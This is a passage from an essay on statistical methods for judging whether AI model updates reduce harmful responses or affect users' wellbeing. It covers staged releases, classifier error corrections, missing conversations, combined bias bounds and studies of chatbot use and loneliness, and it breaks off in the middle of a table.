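Companies often release updates in stages, and having several start dates makes it less likely that one unrelated event explains all the changes. But standard regressions can give misleading results with such data because they partly compare groups just receiving the update with groups that already have it, which Roth and colleagues call "forbidden comparisons".

In a constructed example, an update reduces flagged conversations by 1 per 10,000 in its first month and by 3 from the second month on, as users get used to it. Region A gets it in October and region B in November. In November, B's rate falls by 1 while A's falls by a further 2. Using A as the comparison gives −1 − (−2) = +1, which wrongly suggests that the update increased flagged conversations. Comparing each group only with groups that don't have the update yet avoids this error, but leaves no valid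 comparison once the last group has it.

A staged release is an experiment for as long as it lasts if the company assigns accounts to the groups at random. If the company starts with volunteers or paying subscribers, the analyst must again assume parallel trends.

A region-by-region release also leaves few regions to compare, however many people live in them. A school holiday or local news story affects a whole region at once, so adding users does not average it out. Roth and colleagues suggest, as one option, treating such events as departures from parallel trends and asking how large those departures would have to be to change the conclusion.

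### Changes that arrive with the model

Suppose the company introduces a new routing rule in both regions on the same day as the update. If the rule reduces flagged conversations by 0.6 per 10,000 in each region, it accounts for the second region's whole fall, and subtraction removes its effect from the estimate. If the rule instead prevents 10% of flagged conversations, it removes 1.2 per 10,000 in the first region and 0.6 in the second. Subtraction then removes only 0.6 of the first region's 1.2, and the estimate wrongly includes the remaining 0.6 as an effect of the update. Revising a classifier in both regions on the same day causes the same problem.

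If the rule takes effect only in the first region, at the same time as the update, difference-in-differences estimates their combined effect. Earlier trends and false release dates can't separate the two, because both checks use data from before the rule existed. A staged release has the same problem at every stage if the rule always arrives with the model. As with the E-value, the rule could account for the whole estimate if it were as effective as the model appeared to be.

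The analyst can separate the effect of the new model from that of the rule only if some users received one without the other. For example, on the day the first region gets both, the company could give the rule alone to a randomly chosen half of the accounts still waiting. The difference between the two halves would show the rule's effect with the old model. The analyst would still have to assume that the rule has the same effect with the new model.

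### Comparing users of the same version

Many companies release a model to everyone at once, which leaves no group still waiting for access. Researchers can instead compare people or settings that the release affected to different degrees. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026), for example, compares courses that were more and less susceptible to ChatGPT's influence. This comparison requires a stronger form of the parallel trends assumption, which has to hold at every level of susceptibility.

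A Google researcher, John Tribbia, proposes a related method in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*. A new version may improve more at some tasks than at others, so two people using the same version can experience different quality. The method has human raters score each version on each type of task, and gives every user an average weighted by how they divided their time before the release:

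$$Q = \sum_c w_c\, q_c,$$

where $w_c$ is the share of the user's activity in task type $c$ and $q_c$ is the version's score on it. The analyst then compares users of the same version with one another. Publicity or seasonal demand that affects all of them equally therefore can't explain the result. The weights stay fixed because people may shift towards tasks at which the new version is better, which would mix the effect of quality with a response to it.

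Tribbia tested the method on synthetic data for 100,000 users over 26 weeks and three model versions, with a known effect of quality on how many days people were active.

| Method | Share of the true effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Within-version comparison, before correction | 81% to 88% |
| Difference-in-differences between users | 78% |
| Ignoring which version people used | 63% |
| Using current instead of earlier task shares | 62% |

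Most of the shortfall in the first row comes from using a few weeks of activity to represent people's lasting habits. Dividing the estimate by 0.861, the correlation between users' task shares in different periods, raised it to 1.017 (0.915 to 1.109), against a true value of 1. The same correction made the session length estimate worse, moving it from 0.396 to 0.459, against a true value of 0.400.

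These results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but real users may not satisfy them. In the synthetic data, coding quality rose from 3.50 to 4.41 and creative writing quality from 2.79 to 3.77. Someone who spent 80% of their time on coding and 20% on writing would have seen average quality rise from 3.36 to 4.28, and someone with the reverse split from 2.93 to 3.90. Both gained almost a full point, so the gap between them barely changed, from 0.43 to 0.38. The method therefore relies largely on a lasting difference between coders and writers. It adjusts for their subscriptions and earlier engagement, but as Tribbia acknowledges, it fails if the two groups' engagement would have changed differently for other reasons.

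One of his checks was meant to detect this kind of problem. The next version's quality can't affect current behaviour, so it should not predict current behaviour either. It did, because users' scores for consecutive versions had a correlation of 0.97, and so the check was uninformative.

The method would be harder to apply to harmful responses than to engagement. People who often discuss their distress with a chatbot differ from people who use it for spreadsheets in ways that affect their risk of harm. A routing rule for sensitive conversations would also affect the first group far more than the second, so comparing users of the same version would not remove its effect.

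## Errors that analyses of confounding do not cover

E-values, Rosenbaum bounds and breakdown values all assume that the outcome labels are correct and the records are complete. Usage data seldom meet either condition. Classifiers assign most of the labels, and many conversations are missing because users deleted them, opted out of sharing them or stopped using the product, or because they were filtered out. Mislabelled or missing conversations can create an apparent effect where there is none, and that effect may still have a large E-value.

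### When the outcome is rare

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag. Its precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, which depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common the outcome is.

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but gave no sensitivity or specificity with that estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.07% is the true rate and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among a million users, 700 have symptoms, and the classifier flags 560 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300, or 999 people, so only 36% of its flags are correct.

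| Constructed data, per million users | Users with symptoms | Flagged users | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 700 | 1,559 | 560 | 36% |
| True rate halves | 350 | 1,280 | 280 | 22% |
| Only the specificity changes, to 99.95% | 700 | 1,060 | 560 | 53% |

Halving the true rate reduces the number of flags by only 18%, because the false flags remain. Raising the specificity by 0.05 percentage points reduces it by 32%, even though nobody's condition has changed. A company that retrained its classifier between the two periods could report the 32% drop as a success. This comparison contains no confounding, yet with a million users in each period, the E-values would be 2.3 for the estimate and 2.1 for the confidence limit.

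OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty in a footnote that compares its measurements to tests for rare diseases. Even a highly accurate test for a condition that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. To detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations, the company has to accept some false positives. It also warned that small differences in measurement can significantly change the figures for such rare events.

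A less specific classifier, by contrast, can lower the rate of undesired responses among flagged conversations, because it also flags milder ones. If the share of flags that were correct fell from 53% to 36%, and undesired responses occurred only in correctly flagged conversations, that rate would fall by about a third.

Classifier errors can also distort comparisons between heavy and light users, even when the classifier never changes. Suppose it wrongly flags one message in 100,000, independently of the others. In a given week, someone who sends 20 messages has a 0.02% chance of a false flag, and someone who sends 500 has a 0.5% chance. If the analyst counts anyone with at least one flagged message as having symptoms, the heavy user will appear about 25 times as likely to have them, even if nobody does.

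### Correcting a rate for classifier errors

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. If $\pi$ is the true rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, the expected share of flagged users is

$$p = Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi),$$

where the first term is the correct flags and the second the false ones. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

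In the constructed example, the flagged share of 0.156% gives an estimate of (0.00156 − 0.001)/0.799, or 0.07%, which matches the true rate. But the numerator is a small difference between two small numbers, so a slight error in the specificity can make the estimate badly wrong.

To see how badly, suppose instead that 0.07% is the share of users whom a classifier flagged, with a sensitivity of 80%:

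| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.088% |
| 99.99% | 0.075% |
| 99.95% | 0.025% |
| 99.9% | −0.038% |

A negative rate is impossible, so the assumed specificity does not fit the data. A classifier with 99.9% specificity would be expected to flag more than 0.07% of users even if none had symptoms. Setting the rate to zero would hide this mismatch.

Measuring specificity precisely enough requires checking many users. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 users without symptoms and find that the classifier flagged ten. The estimated specificity is 99.9%, with a 95% interval from about 99.82% to 99.95%. If the classifier flags 0.156% of all users, the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.135%. Errors in the sensitivity matter less here. With specificity held at 99.9%, assuming a sensitivity of 60% or 90% instead of 80% would give a corrected rate of 0.093% or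 0.062%.

Many studies check far fewer labels. *Frictionless Love* (2026), a study of AI companions and signs of behavioural addiction, used language models to extract 11,245 sentences about perceived benefits from descriptions of people's interactions. Human annotators checked the results for 40 sampled interactions. Even with no errors in a sample of 40, the true error rate could still be 7%. That may be tolerable for a common theme, but it is 70 times the false-positive rate in the psychosis example.

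### Relabelling both periods

To compare two periods, a company should run one frozen classifier on the old and the new conversations. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both, the false flags largely cancel when the analyst subtracts one rate from the other:

$$p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}} = (Se + Sp - 1)(\pi_{\text{before}} - \pi_{\text{after}}).$$

When the true rate halves in the example, the flagged share falls by 0.028 percentage points. Dividing by 0.799 gives the true fall, 0.035 points. A specificity of 99.5% would lower the divisor only to 0.795. The absolute fall is therefore much easier to estimate than the percentage fall, which also requires the true starting rate.

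A frozen classifier may still make different errors in the two periods because the conversations have changed. If its input includes the model's replies as well as the user's messages, and the new model mentions crisis lines more often, the classifier may flag more conversations in which nobody is in distress. People therefore need to check a random sample of labels from each period, preferably without knowing which period each conversation comes from.

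Multiplying the number of flags by the share that reviewers confirm gives the number of correct flags. In the example, that number is 560 both before and after the change in specificity, so the false improvement disappears. It halves when the true rate halves. If reviewers checked 1,000 flagged users from each period, the estimated reduction of 50% would have an interval from about 42% to 57%, ignoring any sampling error in the number of flags.

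Missed cases are harder to find. The classifier misses 140 of the 998,441 users it doesn't flag, so reviewers who checked a random sample of 1,000 unflagged users would probably find none. Finding none would be compatible with as many as 3,000 missed users per million, over four times the number who have symptoms. Reviewers can use their time better by checking more of the users who scored just below the flagging threshold, as long as they weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

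### When the human reviewers disagree

The correction assumes that the human labels are right. The 71% to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians concerned whether a response was desirable, which is a different task from recognising symptoms. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

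where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If each clinician judged half of the responses undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and OpenAI's range would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If each judged only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) studies AI harms that people describe on social media. Its annotators agreed on 75.0% of labels for who was using an AI tool and 81.8% of labels for which capability caused the harm, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was almost the same for both (0.400 and 0.397). These figures come from only 12 and 22 cases, so they are very uncertain.

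Random disagreement between raters usually makes a real improvement look smaller. Two raters who are each right 85% of the time, and whose errors are independent, agree on about 75% of yes-or-no judgements. If the true rate of undesired responses fell from 20% to 7%, a reduction of 65%, such raters would report a fall from 29% to 20%, a reduction of only 31%. OpenAI's clinicians may therefore have understated the improvement. But if raters can recognise the newer model from its style and expect it to be better, their errors may favour it.

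### Conversations that never reach the analyst

A company can relabel only the conversations it still has. By the time it runs its frozen classifier, users may have deleted some of the older ones, and others may have expired because some accounts have a shorter retention period.

Missing conversations bias only some comparisons. Suppose a model gives undesired responses in 200 of 1,000 sensitive conversations both before and after an update, and users delete 10% of conversations of every kind. The rate in the remaining records is still 20% in each period. Now suppose the update makes conversations easier to delete, and users then delete 40% of those with undesired responses but still 10% of the others. The later records contain 120 undesired responses in 840 conversations, or 14.3%, so the rate appears to have fallen by 29% although the model has not improved.

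The general rule is easiest to write with odds ratios. If $s$ is the share of conversations that remain in the data,

$$OR_{\text{observed}} = OR_{\text{true}} \times \frac{s_{\text{after, bad}} \; s_{\text{before, good}}}{s_{\text{after, good}} \; s_{\text{before, bad}}}.$$

In the example, the fraction is (0.6 × 0.9)/(0.9 × 0.9), or 0.67. Bias arises when the loss of bad conversations relative to good ones differs between the periods.

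Outsiders have little chance to check companies' published reports for such losses. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* quotes the computer scientist Anka Reuel, who points out that no independent source can corroborate the reports. Reuel and Shayne Longpre lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that combines 24,521 conversations from seven earlier datasets. The conversations were collected with users' consent between 2023 and 2025 and contain 85,633 exchanges between 5,000 users and 52 models. Longpre concluded that no single company's report "tells the whole story".

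Recent usage reports from two companies may have left out erotic conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that the reports did not mention them, despite plenty of evidence that people have them, but the companies may have included them in a broader category, such as content creation. A study of ChatGPT use co-written by the economist David Deming explicitly excluded minors, according to Harvard University (2025), so its data could not show whether parental controls helped teenagers.

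Privacy rules can hide rare outcomes. Anthropic lets some outside researchers query samples of its usage data, but its system drops any group of conversations below a minimum size. If the minimum were 20, a fall from 25 conversations about self-harm to 15 would look like a fall to zero.

Independent datasets also have gaps. WildChat gave people free access to chatbots if they agreed to share their conversations. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), WildChat's non-toxic release excludes conversations flagged as toxic. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used WildChat to study how AI systems fail, but first removed immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts donated by users of companion chatbots, and kept 145 after removing short ones and role-play unconnected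 with the user's real identity. These filters may suit each study's question, but the remaining data would be a poor basis for estimating how often chatbots cause harm.

Analyses of confounding also don't cover the error that arises when a sample leaves out people who stopped using a system. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations because it was about repeated use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. An analyst who applied the same rule to a question about harm would miss anyone who quit because of their first few conversations.

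The choice of dataset can reverse a trend. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that messages per conversation rose about 1.5-fold over the study period in Bing Copilot data but dropped slightly in WildChat. The two products and their users are different in many ways, so selection may not be the only reason the trends differ.

More independent data would help, but rare outcomes require a lot of it. The AI Observatory includes 5,000 weekly users. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a random sample of that size would include three or four people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* reports on 65,689 American adults who shared a year of ChatGPT conversations. At the same rate, about 46 of them would show such signs in a given week. However, they volunteered to share their chats, and people with paranoid beliefs may be especially unwilling to do so.

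### Assuming the worst about missing data

An analyst who knows how many conversations are missing can calculate the most that they could change the result. Suppose the records show undesired responses falling from 20% to 7% of sensitive conversations, a reduction of 65%, and that 10% of conversations are missing from each period. In the case least favourable to the update, every missing conversation from before it went well and every missing one from after it went badly. The true rates would then be

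$$0.9 \times 20\% = 18\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 \times 7\% + 10\% = 16.3\%,$$

a reduction of only 9%. Reversing the two assumptions gives rates of 28% and 6.3%, a reduction of 78%.

| Share missing from each period (constructed) | Least favourable case | Most favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% reduction | 72% reduction |
| 10% | 9% reduction | 78% reduction |
| 20% | 60% increase | 84% reduction |

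If more than 11.5% of conversations are missing, these bounds no longer show that the update helped. For rare outcomes, the threshold is much lower. If the share of users with symptoms fell from 0.07% to 0.035%, one missing user in 2,900 could remove the whole difference.

The extremes are rarely realistic, so it is also useful to calculate how unusual the missing conversations would have to be to cancel the improvement. If 20% of conversations are missing, and the missing ones from before the update failed at the same rate as the recorded ones, then the missing ones from after the update would need a failure rate of 72%. That is about ten times the 7% rate in the recorded conversations from after the update. With 10% missing, even a failure rate of 100% would not cancel the improvement.

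An analyst who has a particular reason for the losses in mind can use a method by Louisa Smith and Tyler VanderWeele, described in *Strategies to investigate and mitigate collider bias in genetic and Mendelian randomisation*, for a factor that affects both the outcome and whether a case enters the data. Severe distress might be such a factor if distressed users get worse answers and delete more chats. For each period, the analyst specifies how much severe distress multiplies the risk of an undesired response and how much the frequency of such distress differs between missing and recorded conversations. The bias-factor formula converts each period's two ratios into a limit, and selection can distort the risk ratio by at most the product of the two limits.

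If those ratios are 3 and 2 in both periods, each bias factor is 3 × 2/(3 + 2 − 1), or 1.5, and their product is 2.25. The true risk ratio could then be as high as 0.79, rather than the reported 0.35. This worst case requires the losses to leave too many severely distressed people in the earlier records and too few in the later ones. If selection affects only one period, the combined bias is at most a factor of 1.5 and the true ratio is at most 0.53.

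*Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias* shows that Smith and VanderWeele's bounds are sometimes wider than necessary and derives tighter ones. For effects in the whole population, the tighter bounds use the probability of being selected. A company may be able to calculate this probability from its account records. Outsiders who don't know it can set it to zero and use alternative bounds that are never wider than the original ones.

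### Combining the errors

Researchers often examine each kind of error separately. *Association between folic acid use during pregnancy and gestational diabetes mellitus* reports E-values for confounding, then recalculates its unadjusted odds ratios assuming that women's reports of taking folic acid had a sensitivity and specificity between 85% and 99%. These analyses show how vulnerable the result is to either error alone, but errors that are each too small to explain a result may explain it together.

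OpenAI's 65% reduction in undesired responses is a ratio of 0.35, or 2.86 when inverted. Suppose that confounding and selection could each distort this ratio by a factor of 1.4, and mislabelling by a factor of 1.5. An analyst who considered them one at a time would conclude that the update eliminated at least 48% of undesired responses. Together, the three could distort the ratio by a factor of 2.94 (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.5), which is enough to explain the entire reduction.

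Some studies summarise this with a multi-bias E-value, as *Severity of infection with the SARS-CoV-2 B.1.1.7 lineage among hospitalized COVID-19 patients* does for confounding and selection. This is the smallest value that could explain the result if every ratio in the combined bound were equal to it. For the 65% reduction, the E-value for confounding alone is 5.2. Allowing for selection in both periods as well lowers it to about 2.2. It falls to about 1.7 if the classifier could also be that many times as likely to label a response undesired in one period as in the other.

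A simulation can replace these worst cases with ranges of plausible values. The analyst undoes the errors in the reverse of the order in which they arose, so labels come first, then missing conversations, then confounding. One run might go like this, starting from recorded rates of 20% and 7%:

| Step (constructed values) | Rate before | Rate after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 20.0% | 7.0% | 65% |
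| Correct the labels: sensitivity 90% before and 70% after, specificity 95% before and 99% after | 17.6% | 8.7% | 51% |
| Add the missing 10%: same failure rate as the rest before, 30% after | 17.6% | 10.8% | 39% |
| Remove confounding that lowered the later rate by a factor of 1.2 | 17.6% | 13.0% | 26% |

The analyst repeats this thousands of times, drawing new values from the chosen ranges each time and adding random sampling error. The middle 95% of the results form an interval that reflects all the errors together. Checked labels and deletion records can inform the ranges for mislabelling and missing data, but the range for confounding has to come from benchmarks and negative controls.

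Analysing each source of error separately can understate the total uncertainty, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the logarithm of the risk ratio of 0.35 has a standard error of 0.1, and confounding, selection and mislabelling each add an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Sampling error alone gives an interval of 0.29–0.43 for the risk ratio. Adding any one of the other errors widens the interval to 0.23–0.54, and adding all three widens it to 0.17–0.71.

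The errors may also be correlated. A launch that attracts calmer users may also introduce a new classifier and an easier way to delete chats, and all three could make the model look better than it is. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would run from 0.13 to 0.93, which is barely enough to show that the update helped.

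## Checking observational estimates against stronger designs

A sensitivity analysis is in effect a forecast of whether better studies will reproduce a result. If a weak confounder could explain the result, a later failure to reproduce it should not be surprising. These forecasts have a mixed record. The forecast was right for caffeine and birth weight, where the result looked fragile and a later trial found no effect, but wrong for vitamin C, where the result looked secure and randomised trials overturned it. Several studies of AI and wellbeing now use stronger designs than a single survey, so researchers can test some claims about chatbots in the same way.

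### Emulating a trial with repeated surveys

The survey that linked daily AI use to depressive symptoms had E-values of only 1.53 and 1.35, and earlier depression was the most worrying unmeasured confounder. In May 2026 the same team published *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), which could take earlier depression into account. It used three waves of a repeated survey of American adults, conducted between June 2024 and January 2025.

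In trial emulation, an analyst writes a protocol for a hypothetical "target trial", then reproduces each part as closely as existing data allow. Analysts also use target trials to find gaps in causal questions. *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults*, an emulation using Australian data, sets a "time zero" at which follow-up starts and repeats the analysis without people who already had depressive symptoms at that point.

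For AI use and depression, the two versions compare as follows.

| Part | A randomised trial | The emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | American adults | Survey participants aged 18 or over |
| Exposure | Told to use AI several times a week or more | Reported doing so at the start |
| Comparison | Told to use AI less often or never | Reported less frequent use or none |
| Assignment | Random | People's own choice |
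| Outcome | Score on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire | The same |
| Follow-up | Everyone, as far as possible | 3,109 of 19,099 people |

The coin flip is the hardest part to imitate. A common substitute is to weight each person by 1 divided by the probability that someone like them would be in their group. In the constructed example of lonely users, 75% of lonely people used the chatbot daily. Each lonely daily user therefore counts as 1/0.75, or 1.33, people, and each lonely occasional user counts as 4. Among everyone else, a third were daily users, so each daily user counts as 3 people and each occasional user as 1.5. After weighting, both groups are 40% lonely and 18% depressed, and the risk ratio falls from 1.57 to 1.00. But the analyst can calculate these weights only if the survey measured loneliness.

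Repeated surveys measure depression when they record AI use and again later, so the analyst can study changes in a person's score. Weighting a single survey does not allow this. With repeated surveys, someone who has been depressed for years and uses AI every day counts as evidence that AI causes depression only if their symptoms get worse.

In the primary weighted analysis, frequent users' scores on the 27-point scale changed by 0.18 points less than other participants' scores (−0.94 to 0.59), which is not a detectable difference.

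### Comparing the two estimates

| Data | Comparison | Difference in PHQ-9 score |
|---|---|---|
| One survey, April–May 2025 | Every day vs never | 1.08 (0.55 to 1.62) |
| One survey, April–May 2025 | Several times a day vs never | 0.86 (0.35 to 1.37) |
| Repeated surveys, June 2024–January 2025 | Several times a week or more vs less often | −0.18 (−0.94 to 0.59) |

Both older coefficients lie above the upper limit of the new interval, but the intervals overlap slightly, so the gap between the estimates is a better comparison. The published intervals imply standard errors of 0.39 for the emulation and 0.27 for everyday use. The gap is 1.26 points for everyday use and 1.04 points for use several times a day. If the samples are independent, the intervals for these gaps are 0.33 to 2.19 and 0.12 to 1.96, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them.

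HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes Perlis and colleagues as writing that "prior cross-sectional findings may have arisen from confounding". That may well be right, but the emulation does not directly refute those findings, because the two analyses addressed different questions.

**A broader exposure.** The emulation counted anyone who used AI several times a week or more as a frequent user, and compared them with a group that included occasional users. In the 2025 survey by Perlis and colleagues, 3,984 people used AI that often, but only 2,152 of them (54%) used it daily. Suppose the older coefficients, which average 0.97 points for daily users, were entirely causal, and less frequent use had no effect. With the same mix of users, the emulation should then have found a difference of 0.54 × 0.97, or 0.52 points, which is just inside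 its interval. The emulation therefore makes a real effect of daily use look less likely but doesn't quite rule it out.

The last wave of the emulation ended in January 2025, three months before the other survey began, and people's habits and the products may have changed in between. The emulation also classified people by how often they already used AI at the start. If AI had made some of them depressed in their first month of use, months before the emulation began, their starting scores would already include that harm, and it would not appear as a change.

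Only 16.3% of participants returned for follow-up. Such a low return rate could allow a large bias, though it does not create bias by itself. If equal shares of both groups returned, a full-sample difference of 1 point would require a difference of about 1.2 points among the missing participants, which is not an extreme assumption.

AI use was also not assigned at random, so confounding can hide an effect as well as create one. Suppose starting a new job lowers a person's score by 4 points. New jobs would then have to be about 30 percentage points more common among frequent users to turn a true increase of 1 point into an estimate of −0.18. That seems a lot for one factor, though a gap of 11 percentage points would be enough to bring a 1-point increase inside the interval.

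Perlis and colleagues also checked whether the effect differed between groups of people, using causal forests, a machine-learning method that searches combinations of characteristics for such differences. They found no significant evidence that it did (p = 0.81). But a search among about 3,100 people could easily miss harm to a small group, and the researchers say they cannot rule out harm to vulnerable people.

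The low E-value appears to have been a sound warning here, because modest confounding may well have produced the original association. But this is only weak support for E-values as a method. Weak associations nearly always have low E-values, and an analyst who called every survey result fragile would have done just as well.

### Taking AI away from people who use it

A fragile finding can still be true, as an experiment from November 2026 illustrates. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

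Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group (p = 0.03). This group also reported seeing more people in person and feeling better supported. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although the fourteen-day group still reported using AI less. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from the chatbot.

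The experiment found no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing, so it does not contradict the emulated trial, which concerned depression, not loneliness. The trial's interval narrowly excludes an effect of the same size on depression, since 0.10 standard deviations would be about 0.7 points on the PHQ-9 and the upper limit is 0.59 points.

Random assignment removes confounding at the start of an experiment, but several other weaknesses remain:

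- **Statistical strength.** The p-value implies an interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. Zhao and colleagues had registered separate predictions for loneliness and emotional state, and did not adjust for testing both. Doubling the p-value, the simplest correction, would give 0.056.
- **Uneven dropout.** In the fourteen-day group 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group. Up to 13.5% of those who finished in the fourteen-day group might therefore be people who would have dropped out of the other. For these people alone to explain the result, their loneliness would have to have fallen by about 0.7 standard deviations more than everyone else's, which is hard to believe. An analysis that weighted people to allow for dropout also gave similar results.
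- **Payment.** Members of the fourteen-day group received $80 if they stayed off AI, and members of the one-day group $5.71. The money is a simultaneous change, and participants also knew which group they were in when they rated their own loneliness.
- **Volunteers.** Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the results may not apply to people who would refuse.

Some people in the fourteen-day group used AI anyway. Zhao and colleagues kept them in their assigned group, which preserves the benefit of random assignment but makes the estimate smaller. Among those who finished, 81% complied fully. If giving up AI affected only these full compliers, the effect on them would be about 0.099/0.81, or 0.12 standard deviations.

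Parts of the analysis are still observational. Loneliness fell more among people who had had their accounts for longer, but people chose when to open their accounts, and early adopters may differ in other ways. The evidence that seeing more people explains the drop is also observational, because Zhao and colleagues randomised access to AI, not the amount of socialising. They describe that analysis as exploratory.

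The effect did not depend on how many minutes a day people had used AI beforehand. Most observational claims about wellbeing, however, compare heavy users with light ones. If the effect of AI depends little on daily minutes, such comparisons could miss a real effect and still show differences caused by whatever makes some people heavy users.

### Two studies of ChatGPT that agree

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies, one of usage data and one randomised. Their *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes the first as an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions. The full account, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports more than 3 million conversations and about 36 million labels, so the 40 million figure probably counts labels. The researchers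 used classifiers to look for signs such as expressions of affection or loneliness, and 4,076 users answered a short survey.

In the four-week study *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

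Both studies found that a small group of people accounted for much of the emotional use, and that the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence. In the four-week study, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and socialised less at the end, even after adjustment for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start.

Fang and colleagues randomised the type of chatbot and the topic, but not the amount of use. In both studies people decided for themselves how much to use ChatGPT, so both findings about heavy use are observational, and whatever draws some people to heavy use could affect both. Their agreement is therefore not experimental confirmation of the pattern in the usage data, and Fisher's complaint about "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind" applies. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab describe the association with extended use as a correlation, not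 as causal.

The results were much less clear on the questions that random assignment could answer. The March 2025 paper reported that people in the voice groups were less lonely than those in the text group, after adjusting for how long they used the chatbot. But the assigned mode affected usage time, which averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. Adjusting for time therefore adjusts for a consequence of the exposure. At six minutes a day, the adjusted analysis compares unusually keen text users with average users of the engaging voice.

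The published coefficients show how much this could matter. With the engaging voice, loneliness was 0.03 points lower at the same duration of use, and it was 0.03 points higher for each additional unit of daily time. If that unit is a minute, the difference without adjusting for time is

$$-0.03 + 0.03 \times (6.16 - 4.35) \approx +0.02,$$

so the apparent benefit disappears. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), another version of the same paper, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

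The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT at all makes people more or less lonely, because every group used it. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the drop. Participants used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, so we can learn little from the results about people who spend hours with a chatbot.

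### Which came first?

A survey that follows people for longer can help show whether loneliness precedes chatbot use or the reverse. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. They found evidence in both directions, but the results depended on how they measured loneliness.

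Folk and Dunn found that increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more for company, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The evidence of harm therefore comes from the cruder measure, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

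The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots for company supports the assumption behind the constructed example of lonely users, whether or not chatbots also do harm.

Following people over time does not account for events that change both their chatbot use and their loneliness. In the study described in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), surveys four months apart asked about major events such as moving house or a breakup. People tended to feel less connected after a breakup but did not use chatbots more, so breakups are unlikely to explain the association, though an illness or a lost job might. Four months is also long enough for someone to become lonely, start using a chatbot and become lonelier still between two surveys. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys.

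### Combining logs, a small experiment and replayed prompts

Unlike researchers studying depression, a company comparing models can run another model on the same prompt. Jin and Syrgkanis combine these extra runs with a small experiment and a large set of ordinary logs. Their method treats what each model would have written and how people would have judged it as separate problems.

Replaying stored prompts solves the first. The randomised experiment solves the second, because its users did not choose their model, so their ratings do not reflect a preference that also led them to it. If $x$ is the prompt, $a$ the model and $m$ a reply, the value of model $a$ for that prompt is

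$$q(x,a) = \sum_m P(m \mid x,a)\; r(x,m),$$

where $P(m \mid x,a)$ comes from the replays and $r(x,m)$ is the average rating of that reply in the experiment. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that these two sources are enough. The logs are not needed to make the comparison valid, and serve only to make the estimate more precise.

In a constructed example, half of users prefer short replies, rating them 1.0 and long ones 0.4. The other half rate short replies 0.6 and long ones 0.8. Model A gives a short reply 90% of the time and model B 40% of the time. In the logs, everyone who prefers short replies chose A and everyone else chose B.

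| Constructed data | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating in the logs | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
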